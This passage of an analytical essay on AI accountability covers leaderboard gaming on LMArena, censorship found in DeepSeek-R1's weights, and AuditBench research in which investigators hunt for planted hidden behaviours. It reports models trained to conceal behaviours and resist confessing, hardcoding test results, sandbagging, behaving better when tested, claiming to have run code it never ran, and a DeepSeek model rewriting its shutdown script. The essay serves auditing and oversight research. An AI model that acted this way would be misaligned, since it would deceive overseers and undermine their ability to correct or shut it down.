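To find out who was doing this, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, nearly all versions of its closed Gemini models, and Amazon was also among the heaviest users of private testing. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The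 researchers suspected that the practice was older. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place, an OpenAI model overtook it six days later, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day, which is hard to explain unless Google was testing several versions in parallel.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if the variants are no better on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is true, but a developer who can withhold the lower score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

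The two sides disagree about how much a developer can gain this way. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations that are hard to reconcile, and LMArena gives a much lower one. If the scores of a developer's variants follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten will on average lie 1.54σ above the mean, the best of twenty 1.87σ and the best of fifty 2.25σ. Dividing each estimated gain by the multiple for that number of variants gives the σ it implies.

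| Estimate | Variants | Average gain | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of results | 10 | about 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main discussion | 20 | about 50 points | 27 points |
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 points | 5 points |

LMArena complains that its critics chose their spread arbitrarily, and the table supports this complaint. But LMArena's own estimate covers only luck in the voting, which fades as new votes come in, and leaves out real differences between variants, which persist. LMArena regards picking the best variant as a service to everyone because it helps developers find their best models. This is reasonable if the developer then releases the winning variant, but Meta released a different one, and more votes would not have corrected that.

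Developers can also use private variants to collect visitors' questions for training. Singh and colleagues increased their share of prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that an automated test with 500 questions cannot show how human voters would respond.

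Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained that LMArena showed its models too rarely. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. Even by LMArena's account, the public saw only the scores that developers wanted to release, which benefited both Google, a closed developer, and Meta, an open-weight one.

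### What followed for Meta and LMArena

LMArena criticized Meta within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please voters. It promised to update its rules. The Verge and heise online judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing ones. But since March 2024, a policy published by LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had limited the public leaderboard to models with open weights, a public programming interface or a public service. The experimental Maverick does not seem to have met any of these conditions, so LMArena shares some responsibility for listing it.

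The later rules deal with the substitution more directly than with private testing. In September 2025, LMArena began marking the scores of models it had first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes came in after release. By April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required any developer that wanted a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Developers may still test several variants in private. Singh and colleagues had wanted a public limit on the number of variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

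Arena is a forum in Bovens's sense, but a narrow one. It can question a developer about one kind of claim and impose one penalty, a lost ranking, which matters because developers use rankings to sell their models. It couldn't fine Meta or make it correct its advertising. The harshest consequences seem to have come from inside the company. LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Meta set up a new AI division that June, but it's hard to say how much the episode contributed, because Llama 4 had also disappointed people for other reasons.

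### Whether a closed provider could have done it unnoticed

A closed provider could have entered a chattier version on LMArena and sold a plainer one under the same name. If the difference had been as conspicuous as Maverick's, users would probably have noticed, and LMArena could have ranked the public service separately. A subtler difference would have been much harder to detect. The provider could recognise LMArena's account and send the tuned version only there. Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guaranteed that a ranked model matched the one on public sale. If people became suspicious, the provider could also switch all its customers to the tuned version, leaving saved answers as almost the only evidence of the old one.

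Meta could not conceal what it had done in this way, because other people already had copies of the released weights. LMArena could test those weights without relying on Meta's servers, and everyone could be sure which model had ranked 32nd.

Meta advertised the score despite the prospect of that comparison. It published the weights on the same day and must have known that people would try them. Publishing the weights may have discouraged Meta from a cruder deception, such as leaving out the word "experimental", since anyone who downloaded Maverick could have challenged it. But Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on Fable even though it had published no weights that could expose them, so Meta might have included the fine print anyway. Meta had also been under pressure to impress. The Verge cited reports that it had repeatedly delayed Llama 4 because the model fell short of internal expectations,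 while the Chinese company DeepSeek was drawing attention with its own open-weight model.

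## DeepSeek-R1: political censorship found in the weights

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. People who tried it in DeepSeek's app soon noticed that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. With a closed model, they could have learned little more than that. But R1's weights were free to download, so outsiders could investigate the cause. They found that a filter in the app was stopping answers and that the model itself had also learned not to give them.

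### Separating the filter from the model

The magazine WIRED compared R1 in DeepSeek's app, on another company's servers and on WIRED's own computer. The app's filters were absent from the other two versions, but a bias from the model's training remained.

An answer in DeepSeek's app depends on the weights and on whatever DeepSeek's servers do to the question and the reply. Another company can run the same weights without DeepSeek's servers, so any censorship that disappears there came from DeepSeek's service. Censorship that remains might come from the second company's own instructions or filters, which testers can rule out by running the weights on their own computer.

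The two layers also look different. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes the app's filter. The group's testers asked DeepSeek's app to list China's Nobel laureates, and the names of several scientists appeared. When the answer reached "Liu", the start of the dissident writer Liu Xiaobo's name, the whole text vanished. A language model cannot delete text already on the screen, so a separate program must have done it.

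The censorship in the weights is less obvious. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that on sensitive subjects R1 usually skips its reasoning and gives a stock answer. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Outright refusals made up only 2.7% of the censored answers they collected. As far as they knew, R1 was the first model whose political censorship persisted when people ran it privately.

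With a closed model, outsiders have no copy running outside the developer's service to compare, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between the model's own behaviour and its external filters "empirically opaque". The distinction matters to a business that wants to use R1 without the censorship, because running the model elsewhere would have removed it if the app's filter had been the only cause.

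Even with open weights, comparing a local model with the app can mislead. The full R1 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so people who run "R1" at home often have one of six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Fortune (2025) ran one of these on a laptop. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs. It refused to say whether President Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. A tester who compares such a model with the app has changed the weights as well as removing the filter, so she can't tell which change explains a difference in the answers.

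### The audit of R1's reasoning

David Bau's group at Northeastern University used the weights to look for information that R1 contained but did not normally give. In Rager and Bau (2025), *Auditing AI Bias*, published eleven days after R1's release, the researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning and let it continue. R1 normally deflected a question about Tiananmen by offering to chat about maths or coding. With a different opening to its reasoning, it described the students' demands and the declaration of martial law, and put the death toll in the thousands. R1 had evidently learned about the events as well as learning to avoid discussing them.

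Another opening led R1 to list subjects it should not mention. The English list included the Tiananmen protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and independence for Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Chinese list was broader and covered any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

These lists are weaker evidence than the account of Tiananmen. The researchers had not suggested any of the subjects, but they had told the model in their opening words that some were off limits, and a language model will readily complete a list whether or not it describes the model's training. Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not yet understand how the lists related to the model's behaviour.

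They called DeepSeek's decision to release the weights "highly commendable", though they expected the audit to lead many users to distrust the model. They worried more about the other leading reasoning models, which outsiders could not examine nearly as well. They were praising accountability as a virtue, in Bovens's terms, and gave DeepSeek credit for openness without requiring it to explain anything.

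The technique can work without access to the weights. A follow-up paper, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), also used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. This was possible because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, Google and xAI, let customers write the start of an answer. The provider of a closed model therefore decides whether outsiders can run this kind of audit, and it can withdraw the option later.

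The follow-up automated the search for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The researchers first tested their program on Tulu 3, whose developers have published its safety training data, and it found more than 80% of the 36 subjects that Tulu is trained to refuse. They then ran it on a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had made from Llama. That model refused requests in all eleven groups of politically sensitive Chinese subjects the researchers list, while the original Llama refused none. The results do not show why. DeepSeek may have trained the refusals deliberately, or the model may have picked them up from its training text, and telling these apart requires the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

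### How much R1 censors

To measure the censorship, Naseh and colleagues compiled 96 sensitive topics from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They put 30 questions about each topic to R1. R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the answers on 86 of them. It censored two-thirds of its answers even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least affected topics.

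They also collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored in English but that three other models did not treat as harmful. They checked the other models because many questions about Chinese politics in an existing collection were dangerous requests that any cautious model would refuse. They then gave the same questions to R1 in other languages and to DeepSeek's other models.

| Model and language | Share of these questions censored |
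|---|---|
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek's six smaller models, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

DeepSeek used V3, a general-purpose model, to make R1. V3's lower rate of censorship suggests that much of R1's censorship arose during R1's own training. But the comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers selected questions that R1 censored.

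*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), a University of Southern California study, found much less open censorship. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 (1.9%), DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the final answer contained none. R1 also tended to leave out words such as "transparency" and "oversight", compared with what V3 wrote when given the same reasoning.

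Neither kind of suppression appeared on 20 unrelated topics, such as the Nord Stream pipeline leak. This sample is small, and if 11.1% of such topics were affected, there would still be a 9% chance of finding none. A finer measure, the proportion of key words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, also differed statistically significantly between the two sets.

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count as censorship. Naseh and colleagues count an answer as censored if it gives no reasoning and praises the government's policy on the topic, but Qiu and colleagues' keyword test might not. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own service, so they could not separate censorship in the weights from censorship on the servers. The error messages must have come from the servers, but either could have caused the missing words.

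### Results that point the other way

Some evidence suggests that the censorship comes more from DeepSeek's website than from R1's weights. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to R1 on DeepSeek's website, to R1 on Amazon's servers and to six other models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each model's answers were from the others'. They also had other language models score the answers for evasiveness and slant. R1 on DeepSeek's website stood out from the other models, but R1 on Amazon's servers did not.

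This result is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, because a model that censored nearly every answer on most topics should stand out in any reasonable comparison. However, the two teams used different questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that Amazon's copy was free of bias. WIRED's test and the Northeastern audit are both evidence that some of the bias is in the weights, but how much is less certain.

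Findings about the smaller models also seem to conflict. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the 70-billion-weight model, but Rager and colleagues found that the same model refused to discuss many Chinese political subjects. This may be partly because Rager and colleagues used a program that searches for refusals and keeps following up the ones it finds, so their results show that refusals exist but not how common they are.

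R1 could also produce answers critical of the Chinese government. In January 2025, a contributor to the Internet Governance Project questioned it in Korean. Its first answers stayed fairly close to the official line, but after a series of leading questions, its answers described forced labour and mass surveillance in Xinjiang and portrayed Xi as a dictator. The contributor concluded that R1 was not simply a propaganda tool. A single conversation is weak evidence of how R1 usually behaves, but this one is consistent with the lower rate that Naseh and colleagues found in Korean.

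Other Chinese models also respond differently depending on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked in Chinese. Human reviewers judged that 78% of a DeepSeek model's Chinese answers and 94% of a Qwen model's had a propaganda slant. An auditor who tested only in English could easily miss this, even with the weights.

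### Altered versions

Perplexity, an American AI search company, soon used the weights to remove the censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them, and released the result as R1-1776. The new model censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions.

Removing the refusals did not make the answers reliable. Naseh and colleagues found a way to get the original R1 to answer, then asked two OpenAI models whether its answers or those of Perplexity's retrained version were more accurate. The judges preferred the original R1 58% and 63% of the time. In one case, the judge found that Perplexity's version had wrongly called the activist Qin Yongmin a student leader in the Tiananmen protests. Language models can misjudge such facts, but the result suggests that retraining may have introduced new errors.

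Rager and colleagues also found that the censorship came back in a smaller version of R1-1776 when its weights were rounded to 8 bits. The rounded version refused to discuss ten groups of sensitive subjects, while the unrounded version refused none of them. Perplexity's own service showed similar refusals, and one of its engineers confirmed that the company had tested the model unrounded but was serving a rounded version. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

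By 2026, many companies were using Chinese models to build their own. In the Semafor article *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reported on an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. Overall, the censorship did not carry over to CTGT's model. For example, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, whereas CTGT's model described "internment-type facilities".

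CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. It also sells customised models, though not ones based on Chinese models. An earlier experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests that the training examples may matter most. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples, and a model trained on the mixture gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. CTGT was teaching its model financial calculation, so its examples may have contained little about politics. A company that trained a model on DeepSeek's answers about history or current affairs could get a very different result.

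Albergotti also concluded that if outsiders can remove censorship this easily, they can remove the safeguards against hacking too.

### Whether DeepSeek had to answer

Outsiders therefore learned a good deal about R1 and could act on it, but they got no explanation from DeepSeek. The company did not answer questions from Reporters Without Borders about its data sources, its moderation policies and its chatbot's similarity to the official line, and it did not respond to Semafor's request for comment in July 2026.

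On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on managing serious risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company argues there that open weights allow outsiders to inspect how a model behaves. Under the policy, DeepSeek will also test models without its servers' safeguards before releasing their weights, because those safeguards do not come with the download. About a week before the summary came out, the consultancy Concordia AI reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

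DeepSeek's risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not political censorship. An ethics committee must approve the release of the more capable models' weights. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the committee's members come from the company's own management, legal, safety and product teams, among others, though it can invite outside experts. The committee does not make DeepSeek accountable to outsiders, though it may catch mistakes.

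DeepSeek's newer models still appear to censor criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving different kinds of political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but 18% of those involving claims critical of China, the largest drop of any model. The drop for the larger V4 Pro was 55 percentage points.

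It is less clear whether censorship has hurt DeepSeek. The news agency IANS, in *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026), reported that DeepSeek's downloads had fallen from 171 million to 35 million and that several governments had banned its use. Censorship may not be the main reason, since governments also worry about hidden security flaws in Chinese models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) came to the opposite view of the market. The two articles may partly describe different customers, since a business that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need DeepSeek's app. CTGT's chief executive told Semafor that financial firms hesitate to use models built on Chinese ones, partly for fear of inherited censorship. That hesitation is a commercial cost to the companies adapting the models as well as to DeepSeek.

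### The forum at home

DeepSeek does answer to the Chinese state for its models' political content. Reporters Without Borders describes interim rules from 2023 that ban AI-generated content liable to incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image. Companies must "uphold fundamental socialist values", and IANS adds that their models must pass security reviews. If R1 had given uncensored answers about Tiananmen in China, DeepSeek would probably have had to explain itself to the authorities quickly.

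This is accountability by Bovens's definition, but the state demands the conduct that foreign critics object to. Publishing weights doesn't change that, and the state could stop companies from publishing them. Since R1's release, observers have speculated that Beijing would force its AI companies to become more closed, but Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases were still coming in August 2026. The case also complicates the argument about shareholders. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in being allowed to operate in China, but the state's pressure to censor would apply to a Chinese non-profit too.

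But the rules seem to leave developers some latitude. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, with mixed results. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. So DeepSeek cannot point to the law to explain everything its models refuse to discuss.

### Repairing a model without an answer from its maker

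An engineer with the weights can repair a model without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. A bank that needs an accurate assessment of Chinese property may value a good repair more than an explanation of why DeepSeek censored the model.

But the developer can still censor later models, and outsiders have to find and remove the censorship from each one at their own expense. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured political censorship in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and released a version without it. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no response from the Qwen team as of November 1 and no independent replication of the company's results.

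The case of R1-1776 was closer to accountability. Perplexity had advertised the model as free of censorship, researchers showed that the version it served was still censored, and the company confirmed the cause and fixed it. Perplexity had made a promise that its customers cared about, whereas DeepSeek had made no such promise about R1. Repairs also reach only the people who choose a repaired version, and users of DeepSeek's own app still get the company's model and filters.

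## AuditBench: whether access to weights helps auditors find hidden behaviour

The researchers who audited DeepSeek-R1 knew roughly what to look for, because anyone could see that the app avoided discussing Tiananmen. Auditors often have no such clue. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested which tools help such auditors by planting secret behaviours in 56 models and having an AI investigator look for them. The investigator did best with tools that only send text to a model and read the reply. But a closed provider's customers often can't use those tools either, and researchers have since built better ones that need the weights, so the result weakens the case for publishing weights less than it seems to.

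### How the benchmark works

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

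AuditBench has four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many readily disclosed the behaviour at first, so the researchers trained the models not to disclose it, using a milder method on half and a stronger one on the rest.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it was told that its target had a planted behaviour, explored until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of target and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

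In all 13 set-ups, the investigator could chat with its target and give it standing instructions, and in 12 it also had an extra tool. Three of the black-box tools change the form of the text that goes into the model. A chatbot normally receives a conversation with markers showing who is speaking, and writes the assistant's next turn. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of that turn, as the Northeastern researchers did with R1's reasoning. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues text that has no markers. The researchers also built a "scaffolded" version of each tool, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the investigator sees all the replies.

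Two of the five white-box tools steer the model's activations to make it more honest or more likely to confess. The other three turn activations into readable text. The logit lens shows which words the model ranks as most likely partway through its calculation. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, each with a short description. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences.

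### What the investigator found

| Extra tool | Access it needs | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | A normal account | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Control of the prompt format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
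| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |
| The other four white-box tools, on average | Activations | 38% to 39% |

The last figure follows from Sheshadri and colleagues' averages for each group of models, and the groups differ a great deal. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, or to about 51% excluding honesty steering. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had the same milder training but had learned from conversations. On models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator's success rate was three or four percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

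The best black-box tools were almost as uneven. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce another when it continues raw text. Few real flaws are likely to be described so extensively in the training data, so the overall rate probably overstates how well the tool would find them. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

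Extra information could make the investigator worse. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Sometimes it had good evidence but did not see what it meant. On a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used the tool.

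A human expert or a stronger model might have learned more from the same evidence. The white-box scores therefore measure how much these tools helped Haiku 4.5, and the weights could reveal much more. Clues from the activations could help a lot when the investigator followed them up. It found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs by chatting, but in eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. It found the bias in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion.

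### "Black-box" tools that customers may not have

All three of the best tools need control of the prompt format. Sheshadri and colleagues liken ordinary chat, which lacks that control, to what most providers' programming interfaces offer. Anyone who has a model's weights controls the text that goes into it, and so can use all three tools. The provider of a closed model decides whether to allow this control. Anthropic, for example, allowed prefilling when its main rivals did not.

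For a member of the public, the relevant comparison may be between success rates of 35.5% with a closed model and as much as 58.0% with a downloaded one. But some of that gap comes from the varied prompts supplied by the second model, which an auditor could also send through ordinary chat. It's hard to say how much, because the researchers did not test a scaffolded version of chat. The closest test used Petri, a program that holds long automated test conversations with a model. Giving the investigator Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate to 30.9%, though Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve sabotage and were not designed to find behaviours like these.

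*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also uses the label "black-box" loosely. Its researchers audited 108 models that they had poisoned to misbehave on a particular task, which the auditor had to pick out of 141 candidates. Reading the models' internal states did not improve on their black-box method. But that method needs next-word probabilities from both the suspect model and the original model it was made from. Many closed services don't return probabilities, and customers can rarely query the original.

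A provider could offer all these controls without releasing any weights, so the results are a good argument for giving auditors more than chat access, but a weaker argument for publishing the weights.

### Who built the test

Several of the AuditBench researchers work at Anthropic, and others took part in its fellowship programme. Anthropic keeps its weights private and would benefit from a finding that auditors can work without them. But the team published its models, training data and code, and other researchers have used them to get much better results from white-box tools.

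The benchmark also depended on open weights, so even the evidence in favour of black-box auditing came from open-weight models. The researchers built it on Meta's Llama and made a second set of 56 models from a smaller one, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. A closed provider's fine-tuning service might have let them plant the behaviours, but they could not have studied the activations or shared the finished models.

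### Better tools that need the weights

Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench, but this seems to be because the version tested pushed every activation by the same amount. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) drew a boundary between honest and dishonest activations and corrected only those on the dishonest side. With their versions, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for the original tool on the same models. That is about as good as scaffolded text completion on those models. But they tested their versions only on the models that had learned from documents, where most tools do better.

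In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. When they attached the adapter to AuditBench's models, which they had not used to train it, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Anthropic staff were among these researchers too.

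The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be smaller than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a bug in the training data for some of their models, retrained them and repeated every experiment, which is probably why their best black-box tool now scores 58.0%. *WaXup* (2026), which refines the adapter method, improved on the original adapter for every category of behaviour in AuditBench's Qwen models.

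False alarms are a more serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter learned to report, it tends to make some up. AuditBench gives little idea of how much this matters, because all 56 of its models have hidden behaviours and the investigator isn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate each guess, and the developer could reasonably dispute it.

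### Audits with a narrower question

AuditBench's investigator starts with almost no idea what it is looking for. Other researchers have studied auditors who know what kind of thing they want to find, and some of those auditors learned more from a model's internals than AuditBench's investigator did.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hold a piece of information and deny having it: a secret word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. A small auditor model then had to guess the secret. When the models were answering ordinary questions, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, white-box tools helped less than black-box methods. Two of the black-box methods, prefilling and user sampling, succeeded more than 90% of the time for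 two of the three kinds of secret. Nearly every method failed on the secret word. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little in the activations to find.

In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attributed this to the models' training data, which was so narrow that it left artificial traces of the secret in the activations. They retrained the models with ordinary conversations mixed in and withdrew the stronger result.

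The evidence for white-box access is better when auditors want to know whether a model's decisions depend on something specific. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) looked for gender and race bias in simulated court cases, credit decisions, university admissions and medical questions. The usual black-box test changes the gender stated in an application and compares the answers. Their white-box test removed gender from the text and steered the model's activations along a scale from masculine to feminine. They later checked the credit results with another black-box test, which replaced the stated gender with first names used almost entirely by men or by women. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each model was to rate men a bad credit risk.

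| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −1.1 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The steering column measures how fast the rating changes along the scale, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two columns. Even so, the usual test would have shown almost no bias in Llama and the wrong direction of bias in Fin-Llama3. The names test supports the white-box result for both models. It needs no access to activations, so a customer could have run something like it on a closed model, but the usual test would have given them little reason to.

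The court results are much less reliable. Cyberey and colleagues tested Saul-7B, a model for legal work, and found a gap in convictions of about 2.5 points when they compared defendants' dialects and about 20 points when they steered the model's representation of race. The larger gap fell to under five points when they calculated the steering direction from different texts. In a black-box test that stated the defendant's race outright, the model instead convicted white defendants more often. An auditor could probably conclude from these results that race affects the model's verdicts, but not by how much or in which direction in practice.

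Fine-tuning offers another way to test a specific suspicion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a nudge. They measured this as

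R = score after training a share *p* of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If R is close to 1 when *p* is small, the model probably had the behaviour already.

The researchers first made five pairs of small models, in which one model of each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out safety warnings. Ten black-box attacks, including prefilling, failed to distinguish the two models in each pair, but training 5% of the weights succeeded. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen model. It worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, too. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, and R for this behaviour was 0.64 with 5% of the weights. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search had found in the same model.

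But an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it. Kane and colleagues chose the seven AuditBench models partly because they showed their behaviour clearly. They have not established how often the method gives a wrong answer, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. They point out that a closed provider could adapt its fine-tuning service to allow this kind of test.

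### What a clean audit leaves open

Weights are therefore most useful for testing claims about something specific, such as that a credit model ignores gender or that a model has no tendency to invent results. They help much less with the claim that a model has no hidden behaviour of any kind, which people often want an audit to confirm.

Suppose an auditor starts out believing that there is a chance *p* that a model hides something, and uses a tool that finds hidden behaviour with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that something is there becomes

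*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

If a model has an even chance of hiding a behaviour, a clean result with AuditBench's best tool (*s* = 0.58) lowers that chance only to 30%. A clean result with ordinary chat lowers it to 39%. The average tool succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group of models, so a clean result there lowers it only to 44%. Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because a tool that misses a behaviour once tends to miss it again. Using chat, the investigator found the models' concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely found their special treatment of Anthropic's researchers.

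These figures apply to planted behaviours. They are an uncertain guide to commercial models, whose hidden behaviours could be easier or harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, age and gender in medical models and audited 163 of the models. All three of their white-box tools helped with race, but steering made the audits of age bias worse. Black-box audits did best when the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning. The training method also affected how much the tools revealed, even though every audited model showed its bias reliably.

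Auditors with access to weights have also failed to detect some hidden behaviour. In an auditing game involving the UK AI Security Institute, a team tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including some that examined the models' internals, could not reliably identify them. Their own adapter produced claims of this behaviour in 33.0% of answers from two such models, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that did not behave this way. That result would justify a closer look but would not be enough evidence for an accusation.

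A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. For this reason, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that finding no failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe. It proposes that auditors check whether the model's activations distinguish tests from normal use, which requires white-box access. If the activations do distinguish them, the model has the information it would need to behave differently during tests, though it may not use it.

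It is therefore hard to interpret a lack of complaints after a developer publishes a model's weights. Thousands of people may have examined the model and found nothing wrong, or they may only have chatted with it. A developer that cites the lack of complaints as evidence of safety should be able to say who examined the model, what problems they looked for, and how often their methods detect those problems when they exist.

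## OLMo and OPEN-1B: what weights do not show about training

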